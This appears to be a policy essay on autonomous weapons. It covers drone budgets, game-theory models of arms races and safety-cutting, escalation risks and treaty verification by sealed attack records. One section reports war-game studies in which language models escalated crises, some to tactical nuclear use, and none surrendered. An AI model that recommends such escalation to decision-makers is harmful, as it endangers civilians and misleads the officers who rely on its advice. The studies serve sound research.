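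Part of this jump comes from regrouping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure combines all the department's work on uncrewed systems. *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (DefenseScoop, 2026) gives a fairer comparison, between the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026 and the $53.6 billion it requested for autonomy, drones and logistics in 2027. That is still a fourfold increase, but a breakdown in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) shows that only a small part of the money is specifically for autonomy.

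| Purpose | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against uncrewed systems | $14.4 billion |
| Moving supplies under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Congress may approve much less. The administration put many of its drone plans into a separate $350 billion package, which the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said in November was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, less than an eighth of the $53.6 billion request. The committee wants more drones, but through steady annual funding. It complained that the Pentagon had committed only half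 of an earlier one-time package almost a year after Congress passed it. So far, legislators have not acted as if rivalry with China leaves the United States no choice.

The administration is also reorganising the military. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to speed up the use of drones and robots across all the services, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. It will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", which would give it some of the powers of the Army or Navy. Under a memo of 30 November, Project Agincourt, the temporary team preparing the command, must send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers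 if Congress does not act (Vincent, 2026). Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

China does not publish a budget for autonomous weapons. Its armed forces aim to complete a general modernisation by 2035, and they displayed uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a parade in September 2025. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. Outside observers cannot tell from a broadcast how much of the work the software did or whether the swarm would keep working under jamming.

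Russia has bought large numbers of cheaper weapons to limit the cost of its war. According to SIPRI, drones have partly made up for its losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. Russia announced in November 2025 that it had formed a separate drone branch. About 79 per cent of its national defence budget is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much it spends on autonomy.

Ukraine formed its own drone branch in 2024 and spent about 40 per cent of its GDP on defence in 2025. In August 2026 it began tendering for ground robots that carry supplies or attack, with a rule that no manufacturer may win more than half of any class (Mukhina, 2026, *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*). It also has a huge collection of labelled combat footage, which its allies lack. The collection contains more than six million detected objects, according to Großwald's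 *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026). On 25 September Britain announced that up to twelve British companies could use this data to train software for drone swarms.

Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds for total military spending, but his figures for AI understate how much governments now want to spend on drones. He did see a danger in the competition, which he called a security dilemma: the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, and their responses can leave every state worse off.

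### Two models of the choice

Game theory can show when such a competition makes restraint impossible. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build weapons that choose their own targets. In the tables below, 4 is a country's best result and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each country most wants to be the only one with the weapons.

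| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both arm and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promises don't help, since each country would gain by breaking its promise.

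A **stag hunt** is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each is tempted to leave and catch a hare, especially if he suspects the others will leave too. In an arms race of this kind, each country most wants nobody to have the weapons.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

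A's best choice is to hold back if it is sure that B will, and to arm if it expects B to arm. A therefore has a reason to arm only if it fears that B will, and enough assurance removes that fear.

The worse it is to be the only country without the weapons, the more confident a government must be that its rival will hold back. If the numbers measure actual benefits and *p* is the chance that B holds back, A should hold back when 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) is greater than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed one half. If being the only country without the weapons meant losing a war, A's payoff in that case might be −5 instead of 1, and A would have to be more than 87.5 per cent sure. Two governments that both want restraint could easily fail to reach that level of trust.

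Restraint is also possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the countries face the same choice every year. Suppose each holds back until it catches the other cheating, then arms permanently. A cheater gains 1 each year until the other country finds out and loses 1 each year after that. If detection takes a year, neither country benefits from cheating as long as it values next year's result at least half as much as this year's. If detection takes four years, it must value next year's result at least 84 per cent as much. A government that thinks it may be at war within months will not value future results that highly.

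### Which game governments are playing

The two games call for different policies, so it matters which one fits. Some of the evidence is observable.

| Question | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| What would a government do if it knew its rival was holding back? | Build the weapons anyway | Hold back too |
| Why does it want them? | To defeat tanks, ships and troops | To keep up with the rival's autonomous weapons |
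| What would it gain by being the only one armed? | A large, lasting advantage | Little, or an advantage that soon disappears |
| What happens if both arm? | Each has a worse result but can live with it | Both face a serious shared danger |
| What would make restraint possible? | Quick detection and penalties | Credible information about what the rival is doing |

Ukraine would want autonomous drones even if Russia had none, because it is short of soldiers and Russian jamming cuts its radio links. Russia uses cheap drones to replace expensive equipment. The Pentagon designed Replicator to counter China's whole military, not just Chinese autonomous weapons. The prisoner's dilemma therefore fits better for drones that attack military equipment, since countries want them whatever their rivals do, and assurances alone are unlikely to stop anyone from building them.

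Other uses look more like a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if the other does too. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made faster decisions, even bad ones. Work worried that the United States would have to match a rival's machines. That reason for building them would disappear if the rival held back. The same may be true of weapons that retaliate automatically, since they also endanger their owners.

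Politicians can also mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing to human-level AI treat it as the best choice whatever others do, but overestimate the benefits of winning and ignore how racing encourages opponents to race. The argument applies only partly to weapons, because a country at war can see the benefit of a better drone within weeks, whereas the benefits of winning a race to human-level AI are speculative.

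### Jamming

Jamming is armies' clearest reason for adopting autonomy, as the higher hit rates in Ukraine show, but the benefit comes mostly from software that attacks a target a pilot has already chosen.

Suppose that near the front, jamming cuts off 70 of 100 drones, 60 of them after the pilot has found a target and 10 before. Software that completes the pilot's attack could let up to 60 of those drones finish their attacks. Letting drones choose their own targets would add at most 10 more, so a commander who insisted that a person choose every target would give up fairly little. At a range of 500 kilometres, nearly all the drones might lose contact before anyone had found a target. The same rule would then be a serious military disadvantage, unless the targets were buildings or other fixed objects at known locations.

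Armies can also resist jamming without autonomy. Ukraine buys drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break. Still, two armies that constantly jam each other have kept human pilots in control of many attacks, so jamming does not force armies to let machines choose targets.

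### Speed

Removing the operator also saves time. Scharre thinks people and machines together usually make the best decisions, but machines alone are much faster. If one army's machines react within a second, its enemy may feel forced to automate too. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow.

Those seconds matter more against some targets than others. A missile flying at 700 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in about 29 seconds, so an officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a shot leaves the defending gun less than 9. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour moves only about 330 metres in those 20 seconds, and a drone overhead can follow it. Speed is therefore a much better reason to automate missile defence than to automate attacks on vehicles or people.

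The hardest case for restraint is an attack by hundreds of drones at once, since no staff could approve every defensive shot in time. But most of the targets would be uncrewed, so a rule requiring human approval for attacks on people would still allow an effective defence.

### Cheap mass production

Hegseth told an army conference in October 2026 that the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones that year and millions in later years. An attack with 10,000 drones needs 10,000 pilots if each drone needs its own, but only 100 people if each person can launch 100 drones. Armies that buy drones by the million will therefore be tempted to buy software that reduces the number of operators they need.

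The economics of attack and defence add to the pressure. If a $50,000 drone forces the defender to fire a $1 million missile, the attacker can win financially even when every drone is shot down. The new American command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange". One answer is to build huge numbers of cheap interceptors, but these again need either many pilots or good software.

However, mass-produced drones need not choose their own targets. A drone can fly a programmed route to a fixed target that people have chosen, as most of the Ukrainian drones that strike inside Russia reportedly do. Labour costs matter most when the targets move. Even then, an army could train more operators, which would be expensive but possible for a country that can afford a million drones.

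### Pressure to shorten testing

Competition can also lead an army to field a weapon before engineers know how well it works. This can happen even without an AI race, as it did with the American V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Investigators found that the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition because of schedule pressure. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

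Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They built the model for races to develop powerful AI in general, but suggested it could apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

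Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and its project is now more likely to end in disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams cut safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they keep complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, to races with *μ* = 1.

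| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every race in the table becomes safer when the teams are less hostile and more dangerous when there are more of them. If *μ*, the importance of skill, rises to 4, cutting corners helps much less, and the risk with two fully hostile teams that know only their own capability falls from 67 to about 8 per cent.

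Surprisingly, teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Once they know their own, weak teams take large risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues consider a single race with no agreement to protect, whereas rivals trying to go slowly together each need to see that the other is doing so. The earlier result is therefore not a good reason for armies to hide their progress.

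The model fits weapons imperfectly. Drone development has no finishing line, and an army can still use drones that are second best. More importantly, a disaster in the model hurts the team that caused it, but when an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a launcher, the victims are usually someone else's civilians. An army loses battles when its drones fail to fly or hit their targets, so it has stronger reasons to test for those failures than to test how often the drones hit the wrong thing. Under pressure, it is therefore likely to first cut the tests that protect civilians. A government can control whether those tests are done, unlike the enemy's jamming, for example by making them a condition of payment to the manufacturer.

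### When fast machines meet

Opposing autonomous weapons can also start a fight that neither side intended. Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with autonomous boats. The first navy's boats fire at any small object that approaches quickly. The second navy's boats launch a small drone to identify unfamiliar vessels, and return fire if attacked. When one of the second navy's boats launches its drone, a boat from the first navy shoots it down, the second navy's boats return fire, and both fleets are fighting before an officer has looked at a screen. Each navy's rules are reasonable on their own, but neither navy could have tested how they interact because each keeps its rules secret.

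Scharre compares this danger to stock markets. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. Nobody can impose a pause on two navies, but the navies could agree on one, or each could program its boats to withdraw after a first exchange of fire and wait for orders. A navy would benefit from this withdrawal rule even if its rival refused to adopt it, provided the boats could retreat safely.

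*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation. The players faced a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous forces. They used different autonomy settings to signal their resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. Because this was one game with invented weapons, it shows how escalation could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is.

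However, leaders may have more room to hold back after losing machines than after losing crews. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The extra room helps only if the exchange of attacks pauses long enough for leaders to use it, and if the machines hit only uncrewed targets.

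### Language models in simulated crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models each play eight countries in imaginary crises over two simulated weeks. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study with newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. No model surrendered or fully gave in, though some reduced their violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

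These results are alarming, but they are hard to interpret without a human comparison, because people may also be reckless in a war game. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison using a less extreme crisis between the United States and China. They found that language models broadly agreed with 214 national security experts but differed significantly on particular actions. Companies have released stronger models since Payne's study, and these may behave differently.

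Most importantly, these studies test the advice that language models give, not weapons. The software in a loitering munition classifies shapes and cannot decide to start a nuclear war. The studies are relevant to officers who use a language model to compare plans in a crisis. An officer with little time to think could approve every step and still escalate too far because the model recommended it.

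### Spread to armed groups

Armed groups might use AI-enabled weapons even if every government held back. Islamic State dropped small explosives from modified commercial drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Image-recognition software is freely available, and a computer like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars. A group that does not care whom it hits also does not need to run thousands of tests.

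This does not prove that restraint by governments is pointless, although some officials think it does. Governments need good defences against such drones, but they can shoot down a drone without using a weapon that hunts people. Mass production by states also affects what groups can get, since a country that makes millions of cheap drones will lose some to theft, capture and corrupt sales.

A group can make a crude autonomous drone more easily than one that works well against decoys, bad weather and jamming. Good software for those conditions needs combat data, which governments can protect. Ukraine lets British companies train their models inside its secure system but does not let the data leave it (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Protecting the data will slow others down but won't stop them, because anyone who captures a finished drone may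 be able to copy its trained software.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rivals have stated a common limit in the most dangerous case, the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public commitment at the time.

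The payoffs explain why the two countries could state this limit. Neither gains much by letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons, and a false alarm could destroy both. The situation is close to a stag hunt, a game in which each side mainly needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. Stating the limit also required little sacrifice, because neither government had announced any wish to automate the decision.

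The Lima statement is not a treaty, and the American administration that made it has left office. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the software used to detect an attack and inform leaders. A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's warning would still control the decision, but might have no way to check the warning.

The statement also does not cover conventional autonomous weapons, although some of them could increase the nuclear danger. If underwater drones could track the submarines that carry a country's nuclear missiles, that country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and so prepare to launch earlier in a crisis. People would still decide whether to launch, but they would have less time.

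## Whether a treaty could be verified and would hold

Even if two rivals both prefer restraint, each needs to know whether the other is cheating. Inspectors can count warships and missile silos, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which a technician can quickly replace.

### Why examining the drones is not enough

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024), a German physicist who works on disarmament, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone with a camera, a radio and a computer cannot attack by itself. Suppose an army has 100 such drones and says that a pilot must approve every shot. Inspectors could ask to read the control software, but Altmann expects armed forces to reject this as far too intrusive. Even if the army allowed it and the inspectors found nothing wrong, someone could upload a different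 version the next day.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify, since inspectors can see guns, bomb bays and the fittings that hold missiles. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up any time soon.

A US government commission on AI called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but wanted research into ways to verify it. That judgement could affect whether the US ratifies a treaty, which requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Verification was a major issue when the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control.

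How hard a treaty would be to verify depends partly on what it prohibits. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do, so a ban on possessing them would require inspectors to prove that a drone lacks an ability, which they cannot do. A treaty that regulated attacks would be easier to verify, because inspectors could use the evidence left by a particular attack to establish how it happened.

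### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking attacks afterwards. Their treaty would require a person to choose every target, with narrow exceptions for weapons such as the guns that intercept missiles. In Altmann's 2024 version, an international agency would check compliance as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who the operator and commander were. The drone separately records when it fires.
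2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. Devices called "glass boxes", because their design is public, store the hashes and the times. The control station also sends its hash to the box on the drone.
4. The agency collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link, while the army keeps the records.
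5. Months later, the agency asks for the records of certain attacks, hashes them again and compares the results.

If a drone fired before its operator gave the command, or its box contains no hash from a control station, the agency has reason to suspect that the drone attacked alone. The army cannot edit the video afterwards to add an operator. An enemy who stole the agency's database would learn nothing useful about the army's tactics. The scheme would also be cheap, because armies already record remotely controlled attacks. A typical hash is 32 bytes long and each attack produces two, so a million attacks would need only about 64 megabytes of storage.

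The agency could request a random sample of records instead of examining every one. If software chose the target in 2 per cent of a country's recorded attacks, and the records showed it, 150 random requests would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such attack.

However, a hash proves only that nobody has changed a record since the software sealed it. A state could seat someone at a console to press a button whenever the software highlights a target. The record would show the operator's hand, the screen and the command, but not whether the operator had exercised any judgement. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would forbid this by requiring commanders to have enough information to assess a target without relying on the machine. The agency could look for violations by measuring how long operators spent on each target and how often they refused one.

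A state could also keep a second fleet without glass boxes, or claim that the enemy had destroyed the boxes. Random requests would not expose either tactic, because the agency can only draw from recorded attacks.

The scheme is weakest for drones that explode on impact, which armies now buy by the hundred thousand. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station before it strikes, and that the station calculate both hashes. The station would then hold all the evidence, leaving the agency no independent record with which to detect a false one. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these drones still need work and that nobody has systematically studied the possibilities for cheating.

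Jamming makes verification even harder. If a pilot selects a truck and the drone finishes the attack after losing its link, the drone cannot send its final data. A state could therefore describe any autonomous attack as one in which a pilot chose the target before the link was lost. The treaty would need to set a maximum time between the pilot's choice and the strike, perhaps a minute, and require the control station to seal a record of the choice immediately.

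The ICRC's proposed treaty would need a different kind of record, because it would allow some weapons to choose their own targets. Before launch, an army could seal a mission file listing the target profile, search area, time limit and maximum number of strikes. Investigators could later compare the file with what the weapon hit.

### Evidence that outsiders can collect

Other measures rely less on records that the suspected state controls.

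| Measure | What it could reveal | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on target type | Repeated autonomous strikes on people or civilian vehicles | Say that a pilot chose the targets, or call each strike a mistake |
| Limits on flight time | Batteries or fuel tanks that are too large | Declare the drone remotely piloted, or fit bigger batteries in wartime |
| Watching for superhuman speed | More attacks than the available operators could direct | Slow the drones down, or exaggerate the number of operators |
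| Information exchange and observed exercises | Undeclared types of drone; units with very few operators | Show observers only the piloted mode |
| Incident reporting | Faults and honest mistakes | Report nothing, or blame an operator |

A drone's hardware can help show how it was controlled. The Russian drones examined in Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas to contact an operator, so no pilot could have steered them to a target. Investigators would still have to rule out that the drones followed a pre-programmed route. If they can read a captured drone's memory, they may also find out which objects its software looks for. A state could try to hide this evidence by encrypting the memory or adding an antenna that nobody uses.

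Verification also conflicts with one of the safety measures in the ICRC's proposal. A drone that destroys itself when nobody can switch it off may destroy the evidence needed for verification too. A protected memory chip would help preserve that evidence, but would make a cheap drone more expensive.

Flight time is easy to estimate from a drone's battery or fuel tank, but a six-hour flight is legal if a pilot is in control throughout. A time limit would be easiest to check for drones with no radio link, since inspectors could weigh the battery instead of reading software.

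Investigators could look for superhuman speed by comparing the number of attacks with the number of operators. For example, eight operators who spend 20 seconds on each target can approve 24 targets a minute. If a video shows their drones diving at 40 different vehicles in one minute, many of those targets did not get a careful human check. The state could avoid suspicion by making its drones wait, but it would then give up much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, so the measure would do some good even if it never caught a violation.

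Altmann's models for information exchange are the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, which is still valid. Under these agreements, states share photographs and basic data about major weapons. States could do the same for drones and let the agency watch exercises and visit bases.

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann argued that a state could hardly hide the extensive testing that powerful autonomous weapons need. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a summary of their proposal, also says that national intelligence services could be expected to detect any programme large enough to be a strategic threat. This argument is weaker now. An army can legally and openly test target recognition on piloted drones, and leave only the final step to autonomy for wartime. Intelligence services might notice a new fleet of autonomous submarines, but they could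 easily miss a software update to 50,000 small drones.

All these measures would be better at exposing regular use of forbidden weapons than at finding a secret capability that a state saves for a major war. Altmann expects the agency to wait months for an army's records, though probably not much more than a year. Detection after such a delay might deter cheating in a long rivalry, but a country that expects to win within weeks could accept being caught later.

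States could try some of this before they have a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes of each government's records, so that a government accused of an autonomous attack could release its records and prove it had not altered them.

### Why earlier weapons bans worked or failed

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to earlier bans. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), for example, uses existing treaties as models. The three most relevant bans had quite different results.

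| | Blinding lasers (1995) | Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where states negotiated it | CCW | Separate process | Separate process |
| The United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined | None joined |
| Official checks | None | Annual reports, requests for explanations, fact-finding missions | Annual reports, requests for explanations |
| Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 | None known | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

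The ban on blinding laser weapons has no verification system, but Gubrud and Altmann list it among the rules that states regularly respect. It needs little checking because armies give up little by obeying it. They may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and permanently blinding enemy soldiers offers few advantages over shooting at them. Armies would give up far more under a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt tanks, so the laser ban is weak evidence that states would obey such a ban without inspections.

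Mines were more useful to armies, but the ban on them still achieved a great deal. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries had once made anti-personnel mines, but by 2023 only about a dozen were still making them or had reserved the right to. Some countries, such as Egypt and Israel, stopped making them without ever joining the treaty. The ban probably influenced these countries, although falling demand after the Cold War may also have played a part.

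A ban on mines is easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons because inspectors can identify a mine without knowing what its software does. They can watch a state blow up its stockpile, and a deminer can recognise a mine years after someone laid it. Gubrud and Altmann say that the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a research project run by non-governmental organisations, has in practice been the independent verification system for the treaties on those weapons. A similar group could document drone strikes, but it often could not tell whether a pilot had chosen the target.

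The cluster munitions ban also influenced some outsiders. It helped end production in the United States, which has not joined the treaty. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them, citing falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales hard to get approved. But in 2023, when Ukraine was short of ammunition, the United States began sending it old cluster shells from existing stocks. Some reportedly passed through an American depot in Germany, which is a member of the treaty.

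### The withdrawals by Russia's neighbours

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out an effective weapon that Russia uses.

Later that month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed more freedom in how they defended the alliance's eastern flank. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave, saying it needed more ways to prepare for changes in its security environment. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five governments said they would continue to follow the law of war.

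Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the treaty, a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that Russia had never joined and used mines on a huge scale. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for armies elsewhere to use them again. A border with Russia therefore did not by itself force governments to leave, though Norway's is much shorter than Finland's.

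The withdrawals are strong evidence that a ban can lose members when a powerful neighbour stays outside it. They also show that the treaty still had some force, since these governments left openly and gave six months' notice instead of breaking the rules in secret.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would face similar pressure. Finland and its neighbours want mines partly to slow a larger army's infantry, and drones that hunt soldiers could serve the same purpose. The proposed ban on targeting people would therefore be the hardest rule for these countries to keep. They would more easily accept the ICRC's limits on other autonomous weapons, which would still allow attacks on tanks in areas without civilians. Negotiators could require more than six months' notice for withdrawal, but that might discourage the most threatened countries from joining.

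### Staying in the CCW

The November 2026 mandate keeps the subject in the CCW until 2028. The forum's main advantage is that the United States, Russia and China are all members. But its record is poor. The CCW adopted its last protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2 a.m. on the final night of the Review Conference, the text still required states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer required the instrument to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both quoted phrases, and by 3:30 both had gone. If one government can remove the word "negotiate", it can presumably also prevent a binding result in 2028.

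Under Article 8 of the CCW, supporters could also ask for a separate conference. According to Stop Killer Robots, the UN would have to convene one if a majority of members (currently at least 65) agreed to a proposal for a new protocol. All states could attend, including those outside the CCW. By September 2026, 70 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). If all 70 agreed to a proposal, they would narrowly form a majority. But some had not explicitly supported a binding treaty, and all had spoken before the group made its final cuts to the text.

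Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could use this wording to claim a veto at the new conference. States could therefore start negotiations this way without Russia's consent, but might not be able to finish them.

### Using the General Assembly

The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, and all UN members can take part. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold reports that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

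Two earlier treaties show that going through the UN General Assembly gets around a government's veto but does not make that government accept the treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. In 2017 a conference set up by the Assembly adopted a ban on nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

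The resolution asked the CCW to do the negotiating, so the 163 votes for it cannot all be counted as support for a new forum. At the Assembly in 2023, a delegation called the GGE the "only and best forum" and objected to any attempt to move the subject elsewhere, according to the United Nations record.

### Negotiating a separate treaty

Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN's procedures, as states did for mines and cluster munitions. In November 2006 the CCW's Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. Norway invited willing states to Oslo the following February, and 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin 15 months later, in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, says 15 months is also long enough to negotiate one on autonomous weapons.

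Supporters of this route argue that a treaty can influence countries outside it in three main ways. Stigma makes using a weapon politically embarrassing. Manufacturers lose foreign customers and investors, as Textron did. Allies that have joined may refuse to store, transport or help use the weapon.

Each of these would probably work less well for autonomous weapons than it did for mines. The public seems to favour a treaty. In a survey by the polling company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported one. But a state can be stigmatised for using the weapon only if people know it did, and a government can say that a pilot chose the target. A manufacturer can also sell the same drone with different software to countries inside and outside the treaty.

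A treaty's effect on alliances would depend heavily on which allies joined. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted a binding law at the Review Conference. If they all stayed out of the treaty, the United States could still use autonomous weapons alongside its most important military partners. Persuading Germany or France should therefore matter more to supporters than adding another ten countries without armed drones.

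Critics answer that a separate treaty would restrain only states that were never dangerous. The withdrawals from the mine ban support this criticism, since Russia kept its mines while its neighbours had given theirs up. But countries other than today's opponents of a treaty could also become dangerous. About 30 countries develop or produce armed drones, and a country that poses no threat now may have a different government in ten years. A ban on transfers could also reduce how many advanced weapons reach armed groups.

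China may be the best reason not to leave the CCW too soon. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that China expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to have one. China stayed out of the bans on mines and cluster munitions but joined the laser ban, which states negotiated in the CCW. A treaty with China's signature would probably be worth more than a slightly stronger one without it, unless getting that signature required adopting China's own definition, which covers no existing weapon.

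### Who would leave the CCW

The clearest calls to pursue rules in another forum have come from people outside government. Løvold wrote after the Review Conference that states serious about protecting people would have to do so, and the Future of Life Institute took the same view. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be prepared to consider moving to another forum.

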